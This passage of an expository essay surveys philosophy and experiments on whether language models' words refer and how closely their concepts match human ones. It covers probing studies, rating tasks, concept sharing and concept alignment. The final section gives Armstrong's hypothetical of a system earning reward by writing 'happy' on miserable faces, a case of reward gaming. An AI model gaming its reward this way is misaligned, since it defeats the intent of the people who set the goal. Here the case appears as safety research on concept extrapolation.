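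Language models have something that partly serves the function of an intention. If a user mentions an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon eats, a capable model will say ants and termites, not what the emperor ate. It continues the user's use of the name, which a program that shuffles names at random can't do. This seems enough to distinguish the two, though whether it counts as an intention is disputed.

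Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is about words, while Coelho Mollo and Millière's is mainly about internal states, so both could be true, or only one. The word "Peano" in a model's output might refer to the mathematician because it is a word of English, even if no state inside the model had the function of tracking him.

### Going round the problem

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models get around the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. They use category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. In the first, the person consults texts and interprets them, and in the second, the person prompts a model and interprets its answer.

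Let h be the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the person takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Any claim in the answer that the reliable texts would not have supported is a hallucination, even if it is true. A false claim that those texts support is not a hallucination, so a model trained on the best chemistry of 1750 could have said, without hallucinating, that burning releases phlogiston.

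Ambiguous prompts are harder. Suppose two people, one in Amsterdam and one in La Paz, type the same question about how hot their kettle will get. Water boils at about 88°C in La Paz, so a model that has to be right for both people can state only what is true in both cities. It can say that the water will be hot enough to scald, but not that it will reach about 100°C, which would be wrong in La Paz.

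If Floridi and colleagues are right, a model's apparent grasp of meaning derives entirely from people's experience. Better sources and more checking would make the model more reliable but wouldn't give it any understanding. Their diagram has an arrow for people's direct experience of the world but no such arrow for the model, and it leaves the user to give the model's output its meaning. Critics should examine these assumptions, because the mathematics can't prove them. Mandelkern and Linzen would say that the output already refers before anyone interprets it. Most people who talk about uranium also rely on content that others have grounded, and nobody concludes that they fail to refer to it. The definition of a sound answer is useful whoever is right about reference.

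### Profiles instead of hooks

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee accepts that reference can pass through language, but thinks the usual picture of a word hooking onto a thing is too simple. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee proposes that people refer through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and social uses. We can't inspect other people's profiles, so we judge that someone is referring to Paris from their ability to distinguish it from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to it later in the conversation.

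Rhee then explains how a model could store such profiles. People's dealings with the world shape what they write, and training turns the patterns in their writing into numbers. The profile of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is spread over many numbers that are also used for other profiles, and the context determines which parts of the profile become active. As evidence, Rhee cites studies that found features inside models corresponding to particular entities, facts and emotions.

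On this view, a model's words may refer in a limited way that derives from how people use them, without the model perceiving or understanding anything. This reference could also be uneven, with a rich profile for Paris and a poor one for a village few people have written about.

The questionable premise is that our evidence for reference shows what reference is. Putnam had the same poor profile for elms and beeches, yet his words for them referred to different trees. Somebody could have equally detailed profiles of Judy and Trudy and mix up none of their words, but only history would make one of the names Judy's. Rhee does include that history, as the source of the patterns in the text. The profile then explains how a model uses a name sensibly, but it is mostly the history that connects the name to its bearer.

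### Models that see and act

Many of these arguments concern models that learn from text alone. Leading models now also take in images, and *Agentic Large Language Models* describes systems that search the web, run code and respond to the results. These abilities matter much more to some positions than to others.

| Position | Does it depend on text-only learning? | What images and tools could add |
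|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Yes | Contact with something other than linguistic form |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | No | New functions, if success in seeing or acting shapes training |
| Piantadosi and Hill | No | Links from words to images and actions |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | No | Little, since the words already have a history |
| Floridi and colleagues | Partly | Information that no person wrote down |
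| *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* | Partly | Profiles that include more than traces of language |
| Cojocariu | No | Little, unless the model also learns through its own encounters |

Training on images weakens the octopus argument the most. Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks or sounds. A photograph of a coconut isn't language, so a model that learns from photographs and captions receives something besides form. A defender may be right that a photograph is just more data, but that is a different argument, closer to Searle's response to the robot reply, and the defender would have to explain why signals from the eyes are more than data for a brain.

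Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are not necessary if training on text alone can create the right functions. To show that they are not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine, in the 2023 version of the paper, implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model that learned to predict these recordings would have extremely rich links between words and sensations, but it would still be learning from people's dealings with the world rather than its own.

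Coelho Mollo and Millière's real example is CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They doubt that its states refer to anything, because its training rewards only correct matches. This seems too strict, because if predicting moves can lead a model to track an Othello board, matching thousands of dog pictures to their captions could lead one to track dogs. Their argument about giving a model a body is stronger. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate system moves the robot. The language model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Newer robot models do learn from successful actions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this can create new functions.

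Software can give an agent similar feedback even if the agent has no body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, imagine an agent that tries to earn money online by selling code and data processing, and learns which methods pay best. If the agent wrongly believes it has deleted a file, it can discover the mistake by looking for the file, without relying on a human's opinion. This answers part of Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed standards, at least for files, programs and account balances. It does much less to answer the complaint for coconuts, which the agent still knows only through other people's words and pictures.

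A model whose connections stay fixed can use a search result in its next answer, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument it gains no new function unless training rewards such successes. They leave open whether what represents the world is the model, the model together with its tools, or some part of the combination.

They also raise the possibility that models' states represent things for which people have no concepts. A state that helps a model write about dogs might track dogs, or some mixture of dogs, wolves and the ways people talk about pets. Even then, the word "dog" in the model's answers could refer to dogs, because English speakers have long used the word that way.

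## How closely language models' concepts match human ones: the measurements

Experiments can measure how closely a language model's concepts resemble human ones, but they can hardly settle whether its words refer to anything. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the resemblance is the main question. Researchers either examine the vectors inside a model or give it tasks that psychologists have given to people, and the two methods often give different results for the same concepts.

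### A map of the sky inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts the vector for a token, such as "Sirius", using the vectors for the tokens before it. Each vector contains thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what it encodes just by looking at them.

A linear probe tests whether the vectors contain a particular piece of information. To test for the heights of mountains, a researcher would collect the vectors for many mountains and find the weights that make

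estimated height = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + b

come closest to the true heights. Here v₁ to vₙ are the numbers in a mountain's vector, and b is a constant. The researcher then applies the same weights to mountains that played no part in choosing them. If the estimates are still good, the vectors contain information about height that a simple weighted sum can extract.

In an early study in 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained models arranged colour words with how people perceive the colours. The two arrangements partly matched, so the models had learned something from text about which colours look alike, as people born blind do from conversation.

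Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in language models. They chose 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 others such as the Andromeda galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "stargazers spot X right beside", and recorded the vector at the end of each in seven models that anyone can download and inspect. After reducing the vectors to the few directions in which they varied most, they fitted three weighted sums, one for each coordinate of a point on a sphere. They estimated each object's position using weights fitted only to the other 187.

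In six of the seven models, the median error at the best layers was between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guesses would be wrong by about 90 degrees, and a typical constellation extends 10 to 15 degrees from its centre. A probe using eight directions has only 27 adjustable numbers (eight weights and a constant for each coordinate), far too few to memorise the positions. The arrangement also fitted a sphere better than a flat chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich suspect it arises because writers tend to mention neighbouring stars together.

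Decoding a position doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe did badly on the seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers asked that model for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. Other models were about as accurate when they could reason before answering, so they must have used something more precise than the map the probe found. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the map does for the models. One way to find out would be to alter the map and see whether the answers change, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's board.

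The map also almost vanished from the main directions when the sentences were about a star's temperature or the origin of its name. This fits the dynamic view of concepts.

The probe also doesn't show that the vectors are about the sky. The researchers supplied the true positions, and a probe trained on a rotated or mirrored map would fit equally well. As with Putnam's shuffled names, something outside the map has to connect it to its referents.

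### Smell, touch and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and people rate about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing datasets. In one, 829 people had rated words on seven features not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience things through six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and an early version of Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human raters. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

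For each model and feature, they asked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the last two rows. Unlike GPT-3.5, it had learned from images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with sight. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26% for Gemini, which had also learned from images, and its text-only predecessor, PaLM. Images may well have helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Xu's team concede that they couldn't isolate the cause.

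Text may contain the information even when a model's ratings are poor. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected people's ratings of Chinese words on the same 11 dimensions of sensation and movement. They used simple regression to predict these ratings from representations learned only from text. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

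Further training can also bring out such information. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, asked GPT-4o-mini for ratings and used them to calculate how far apart each pair of words was on these dimensions. The model's distances had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's. After the model was trained on human ratings in English, the correlation rose to 0.72.

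Training the model on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so it wasn't just memorising ratings for particular English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also raised the match on movement from 0.11 to 0.35. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, and the model did no better than before on five of the 11 dimensions.

Such training teaches a model to predict how strongly people associate a word with smell. Wu and colleagues suggest that it can steer the model towards more "grounded" patterns, but this is too strong a claim if grounding means contact with the world, because the model still hasn't smelled anything.

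### What comes to mind for "justice"

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better. The gap that Xu's team found may have narrowed, although the two tests used different words and dimensions.

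The same models did far worse when they had to generate associations with words. In the first of two experiments, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensation and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For "justice", anger at a wrong might count as an emotion and "law" as a verbal association. For each word, they compared the share of the model's answers that fell into each kind with the share of people's answers that did.

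| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating nouns on given dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Listing properties, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.91 |

In the first experiment, all the models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models didn't reliably resemble people more closely. The three leading models that the researchers compared in detail resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

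A language model had sorted the answers, but when the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014. A bigger worry is that the first experiment compared models reading English words with people who had read the German originals. The second experiment, which used 236 other abstract words and a different set of categories, makes translation a less likely explanation for the gap.

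The human figures compare group averages, which makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one person, who would probably also fall short of 0.97. The individuals Barsalou studied agreed with each other much less than Rosch's groups did. But individual quirks wouldn't make all 21 models favour verbal associations over emotions, so part of the gap must be real.

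Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the dimensions when asked about them directly but, when answering freely, don't use them as people do. They also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that tracked dimensions such as "sensorimotor" and "social". When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties of the matching kind. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the feature can affect what the model writes.

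"Grounding gap" is a slightly misleading name, because the experiment measures which associations a model produces first. A model that lists "law" before "anger" for "justice" differs from most people in its associations, but it could still apply the word to the same things.

### Fruit without a typical fruit

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested models against the original data on typicality. They combined ratings from Rosch's 1970s studies with those of McCloskey and Glucksberg, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They needed access to the models' vectors, so they tested more than 40 open models but not closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude.

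They first used a standard clustering method to group the items by how close their vectors were, then compared the groups with the human categories. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 with vectors from the input layer and about 0.55 with vectors from their best layers. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 0.60.

To test typicality, they measured how closely the vector for an item such as "robin" pointed in the same direction as the vector for its category, "bird". For most models, this closeness correlated at less than 0.2 with people's typicality ratings. BERT again did better, at 0.38.

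A model can get the categories right and typicality wrong because clustering doesn't depend on where items lie within a group. Suppose all the birds lie within one unit of one point and all the fruits lie within one unit of another point ten units away. Any sensible method will separate birds from fruits, even if the penguin is in the middle of the birds and the robin is at the edge.

The results also depend on which layer is measured. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's typicality ratings less well than the input layer did. A researcher who examined only one layer could therefore conclude that models are good at categories or that they are poor at typicality. Reporting only the best of several dozen layers also tends to overstate a model's performance, because the top layer may score well partly by luck.

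Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress concepts more efficiently than people, who keep richer but less compact ones. They scored each way of grouping the items by adding two quantities, with lower totals counting as more efficient:

score = information needed to say which group an item is in + average squared distance from the centre of its group

If eight items form two groups of four, it takes one bit of information to say which group an item is in. If each item forms its own group, it takes three bits, but the distances within groups fall to zero.

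The models' groups scored better than the human categories, but this was almost guaranteed. The score depends on distances between the models' own vectors, and the clustering method works by making those distances small. People don't form categories to minimise those distances, so we can learn little from the result about how efficiently people organise concepts.

The typicality result is more informative, but it too depends on the method. The direction of a word's vector also reflects how often the word occurs and in what kinds of sentences, which may have little to do with what makes a robin a good example of a bird.

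Models' concepts sometimes look more like human ones when researchers ask about them directly. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), twelve models rated how characteristic various properties are of a kind. People think that having four legs is part of being a dog, while being red is merely common among barns. All twelve rated properties of the first sort as more characteristic, and nine ranked seven types of property in the same order as people did.

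But models don't always answer questions the way people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of a category, such as an occupation, and compared their answers with people's. Across 14 categories, an average of 75% of models gave the most common model answer, while only 34% of people gave the most common human answer. The models and people had the same favourite in five categories. The comparison exaggerates how alike the models are, because it counted each model's most frequent answer over repeated attempts, while each person answered once. Of the model answers counted, 92% were ones that at least one person had also given.

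### Human-like concepts from text

Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model has to supply the word for a description such as "Earth's natural satellite". Before each test, they showed the model other descriptions with the correct words. With 24 such examples, Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict text, gave exactly the right word 89% of the time.

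The model did more than copy labels from its examples. When the researchers gave it the test description paired with a wrong label, such as a random word, and no other examples, it repeated that label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

The researchers then took the vector from which the model predicted each word, and used these vectors to predict human judgements.

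- The similarity of pairs of vectors had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts were. For an older kind of word vector, the figure was 0.46.
- When each item went into the category whose average vector was nearest, 91% ended up in the category people had chosen. Comparing items with stored examples worked about as well.
- For 48 of 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, the vectors' predictions had a correlation of more than 0.5 with people's ratings.
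- When people chose the odd one out of three pictured objects, the vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and people's own disagreements limited the best possible score to about 68%.

The model's score on the last test was therefore a little over halfway from chance to the best possible score. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture.

The vectors also predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects. They did well in regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. A representation built from people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity than the vectors did in the regions that first process what the eyes see.

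The favourable and unfavourable results don't contradict each other. Both studies tested Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but they gave the models different text and extracted different vectors from them.

| | Shani and colleagues | Ningyu Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model read | A word, by itself or in a short fixed prompt | A description, after several examples of the task |
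| Which vector they used | The input layer's, or that of the layer that best separated the categories | The one from which the model predicted the word |
| How they tested structure within a category | Closeness to the category's name | Ratings on particular features, such as speed |

A word alone can be ambiguous, since "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A description removes the ambiguity, and the examples make clear that the task is to identify a thing. The feature scales are also more specific than typicality. A model might represent how fast and large each animal is without combining these features as people do when they judge which animals are typical.

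The pattern of similarities was fairly stable. The pattern the model produced after one example had a match of 0.80 with the one it produced after 120, and the match rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. This is compatible with the disappearing map of the sky, because there the researchers had changed the question, whereas here it was always to name the thing described. Ningyu Xu and colleagues note that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text. They have shown that a human-like structure can arise from text, but not how much of a model's everyday output depends on it.

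In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" on a small grid. The agent's vectors for the instructions had no meaning at first and changed only as it learned to copy successful actions. Yet they matched those of several text-trained models with scores of 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1, almost as high as the text-trained models' scores with one another.

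The match is less surprising given how small this world is, with only 108 instructions made from six phrases, three kinds of object and six colours. Any system that represents "the red ball" and "the blue ball" as partly alike will have much of the same structure, however it learned. The experiment shows that learning from action and learning from text can lead to similar arrangements of simple instructions. Showing the same for concepts such as "kick" or "heavy" would take a far richer world.

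### Stating a rule and breaking it

A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argued in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that short exams work for people because of this consistency. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

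An interpretation of a concept labels every possible example or definition of it as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a "keystone" if a person could answer all of them correctly only by having the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation is wrong elsewhere. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

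"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, their failure rate was 0.55 for judging examples of it and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples.

The first of these figures is double the models' actual error rate for judging examples, which was about 28%. The researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, halves the other two figures as well, to 20%. That seems to be a mistake, because the researchers describe doubling only for tasks where a guess has an even chance of being right, which isn't true of writing a sonnet.

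The critic's main objection is sound, however. The researchers gave no figures for people on the same tasks, and people also fail to apply rules they can state, as some did with even numbers in Lupyan's study. Still, most people who understood these concepts would probably get less than 28% wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether its answer was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.04.

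The critic found it puzzling that reasoning made models more consistent without making them fail less often. One explanation is that a model can be consistently wrong. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, but it misjudged about a quarter of its examples. That looks more like an ordinary misunderstanding, or a disagreement with the people who labelled the examples, than an empty definition. Some of the labels were open to dispute, since they recorded experts' opinions about which psychological biases appeared in Reddit posts.

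*PotARCin* (2026) avoids this problem with puzzles in which a rule turns one grid into another. Five models had to write the rule as a program, which a computer can check, and then use the rule in other tasks. When a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another task, that answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17% on another.

These low percentages don't measure how often the models fail, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. More importantly, such cases occur even when nobody can dispute the rule. The models wrote down everything they needed to answer correctly, but didn't follow it when they answered.

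## What it takes for people and machines to share a concept

A model that writes down a correct rule and then breaks it seems to share the concept in one way but not in another. People can also share a concept in some ways and not others. A vet and a city child both talk about horses, but they agree on only some of what they believe about them.

### Three standards

On the strictest standard, two thinkers share a concept only if its content is identical for both. A looser standard requires the content to be similar enough. The loosest requires only that the two coordinate successfully, as when the child says a horse is limping and the vet goes to the right animal.

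Similar content is a compromise that appeals especially to people who think that all our beliefs about horses help determine our concept of a horse. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against it in *Holism* (1992) on the grounds that similarity presupposes identity. Suppose we say the two concepts are similar because the vet holds eight of the child's ten beliefs about horses. One of the eight is that horses eat hay. The vet and the child both believe this only if they share the concepts of eating and hay. If those concepts are merely similar too, we need more shared beliefs to explain why, and so on. Fodor and Lepore made a related objection to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who treated concepts as positions in a space. Two positions can be close only if they are in the same space, so both thinkers would need the same dimensions.

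One reply, also open to theory theorists, is that the referent must be identical but the beliefs need only be similar. This works better for horses than for furniture, because people may not agree on what "furniture" covers.

Churchland replied by comparing distances instead of positions. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) trained neural networks to sort colours, varying how the colours were encoded and how many internal units the networks had. Positions could not be compared directly across networks, but the distances between colours followed much the same pattern. If the distances between three colours are 1, 4 and 5 in one network and 3, 12 and 15 in another, they correlate perfectly, even if the second network has twice as many dimensions.

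Fodor and Lepore could answer that somebody still has to know which point in each network stands for red. Laakso and Cottrell knew because they had shown both networks the same colours. So their comparison did depend on something identical, a set of things in the world rather than a set of beliefs.

### How many concepts of a finch?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the versions of ordinary concepts that people hold. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person compared one animal or politician with 36 pairs of others and then answered the same questions again. People repeated their first answer 88% of the time.

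A statistical model then grouped people whose answers were alike. It preferred fewer groups, and it allowed for the fact that people sometimes contradict themselves. It found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The researchers estimated how many versions they had missed with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its simplest form,

estimated total = versions found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

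where f₁ is the number of versions that only one person held and f₂ the number that exactly two people held. If a sample contains ten versions, with four held by one person each and two held by two people each, the estimate is 10 + 16 ÷ 4, or 14. Many versions with a single holder suggest that a bigger sample would contain more. A refined form of the method gave totals of up to about 50 for some words.

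The chance that two random people hold the same version of a concept depends more on how common each version is than on how many versions there are. It equals the sum of the squares of the versions' shares. With five equally common versions, the chance is 20%, but if 80% of people hold one version and 5% hold each of the other four, it is 65%. Marti and colleagues estimate this chance at 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

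People were largely unaware of the variation. On each question, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to say about two-thirds, whether most people agreed or hardly anyone did. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above about 80%.

The study reports that two random people agreed 50% of the time on average, and as little as 33% of the time for some words. This is puzzling because when a question has only two possible answers, two random people must agree about half the time or more, so 33% can't be a simple rate of agreement.

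Marti and colleagues conclude that most people we meet don't share our concepts. That follows only under a strict standard for sharing a concept. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a chicken or an eagle and still agree on which birds are finches. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of versions of each concept was similar. But people agreed that seals are slippery and disagreed about whether they are graceful, which isn't really a disagreement about what a seal is. The study is good evidence that people's conceptions of the same thing differ and that they don't notice, but much weaker evidence that they are talking about different things.

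### How partners settle on "the ice skater"

When people do notice a difference, they can usually resolve it by talking. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied this with 12 abstract figures that had no names. Two students sat out of each other's sight, each with a set of the same figures. One described the figures in order, and the other arranged the second set to match. They did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

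At first the person giving directions might say that a figure looked like someone ice skating, with two arms stuck out in front. Their partner could ask a question, suggest a different description or say that they had found the figure. By the last round, "the ice skater" was enough. The average length of a description fell from about 41 words to about 8.

Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) called such agreements conceptual pacts. In their experiments, partners who had several shoes to tell apart might settle on "loafer" for one of them. They often went on calling it the loafer when it was the only shoe left and "shoe" would have been enough. They were less likely to do this with a new partner, so they were keeping to an agreement with a particular person, not just following a habit.

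These partners succeeded without needing identical content. One might have been looking at the skater's leg and the other at the arms. They had to agree on which figure the name picked out, and they had tested the name only against the other 11 figures. If somebody added a figure that looked even more like a skater, the partners would have to talk again. Successful coordination is therefore weak evidence of how two people would apply a word to cases they haven't met yet. People can often tolerate this uncertainty because they can ask each other what they mean.

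### Concepts before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines must align their concepts before they can achieve value alignment, the goal of getting AI systems to act on human values. A young child who sees equal amounts of juice poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believes the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about how to pour it. Machines make stranger mistakes, as when one image classifier learned to label pictures "wolf" if they had snow in the background. Such a system might protect snow if someone told it to protect wolves.

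Rane and colleagues support their case with a thought experiment of Quine's. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and Quine argued that no amount of watching the speaker would settle which. They conclude that fluent use of language can't show that a machine shares our concepts, and that we should look for a shared conceptual structure instead. But Quine's argument applies to two people as much as to a person and a machine. A shared structure wouldn't settle the matter either, since shuffling the names, as Putnam does, changes what they refer to but keeps the structure.

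Their practical proposal, which doesn't depend on Quine, is to find out how well people understand one another's concepts and hold machines to at least that standard. An AI system should also be able to adjust its understanding in conversation, as people do. They point out that nobody knows what happens to a model's concepts when developers train it on people's ratings of its behaviour.

Sharing concepts isn't enough for sharing values, because a swindler can understand honesty without valuing it. The claim that shared concepts are necessary seems right for any value that somebody has to put into words or infer from behaviour.

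An earlier experiment, in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), shows how the inference can go wrong. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. On some days she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it's unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the city perfectly will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

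Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. Its standard form rests on the same assumption as this observer's. The alternative is to infer Alice's preference and her picture of the city together. Suppose she makes three trips. On the first, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. On the other two, she could reach it only through the unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that she makes the choice that fits her preference and her picture of the city 95% of the time, and that the four possibilities in the table are equally likely to begin with.

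| Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked building? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building compares only the two "yes" rows and gives the bakery a probability of 5%. An observer who considers all four rows gives it about 90%.

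The researchers' simulations gave the same result. They used small grids in which some blocks had passages that a traveller could overlook. When the traveller had missed the passages and preferred the goal behind them, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% worked out this traveller's preference, and at least 98% got each of the three easier cases right. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but four cases are too few for these figures to mean much.

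Rane and colleagues also calculated how badly a machine could do if it acted on the wrong inference. For a given error about the person's picture of the world, the upper limit on the loss is proportional to γ ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight the machine gives a reward one step later, relative to 1 for a reward now. That expression equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit is much higher for machines that plan far ahead.

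The experiment is convincing about inference, but it uses the word "concept" too broadly. Alice knows what an unlocked building is and just doesn't know that this one is unlocked. The machine also had an easy task, because the researchers had told it the one thing that travellers might overlook. In a real city, travellers could overlook countless things, and somebody who lacks a concept may be harder to model than somebody who lacks a fact.

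### A fence with no height

A machine may also acquire concepts that people lack. In *The Problem of Alien Concepts*, Sotala (2015) imagines a creature that lives on a flat surface, where somebody has drawn a rectangle around a forbidden area. The creature then discovers that the world has a third dimension. The rectangle's sides might extend upward as walls forever, or stop at some height, with or without a roof.

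In coordinates, the old rule might forbid every point with x between 0 and 10 and y between 0 and 5. Once points also have a height z, the rule covers only those where z is 0. It could be extended upward as an endless column, a box three metres high or a pyramid, since all of these match the old rule at z = 0. More examples from the surface don't help to choose between them, because every such extension fits all of those examples. An AI system could face the same problem if someone told it to stay out of an office and it then learned to use the office's computer network. It couldn't tell from the floor plan whether using the network counts as going in.

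Sotala compares this with the arrival of aircraft, when courts had to decide whether landowners could forbid flights over their land. The law already had a rule about height, so the history differs slightly from the puzzle. The design podcast 99% Invisible traces the rule to a 13th-century maxim that whoever owns the soil owns everything up to heaven and down to hell. In 1587 an English court relied on it to let a landowner build right up against a neighbour's window. Applied to aircraft, it would have made every flight a trespass against thousands of people. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the US Supreme Court said the doctrine had no place in the modern world, although it held that very low military flights over a chicken farm did take something from the farmers.

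The rule for land covered the new case, but it gave an answer that hardly anybody wanted. The court had to ask what owning land was for. Sotala also suggests in *Concept Safety* (2019) that concepts can be seen as tools for achieving our values. If so, a machine that knew why the area was forbidden could make a reasonable guess about whether the fence needed a roof. It would need one if it was there to keep birds off fruit, but not if it was there to keep children away from a pond.

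The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem "model splintering", which happens when the features used to define a goal no longer occur together because the world has changed or the machine has learned more about it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he says that an old concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. The concept of energy used before Einstein has one successor in relativity. "Hot" has at least two, the temperature that physicists measure and the sensation of heat.

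In Armstrong's toy example, a system gets rewards for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them, but not for pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". These examples don't show whether the reward is for the smile or the word. If the system later learns to change the text, it could collect rewards by writing "happy" across miserable faces. Armstrong wants the system to detect when the smile and the word no longer appear together, and then to produce several candidates for what the reward was about instead of continuing with one.

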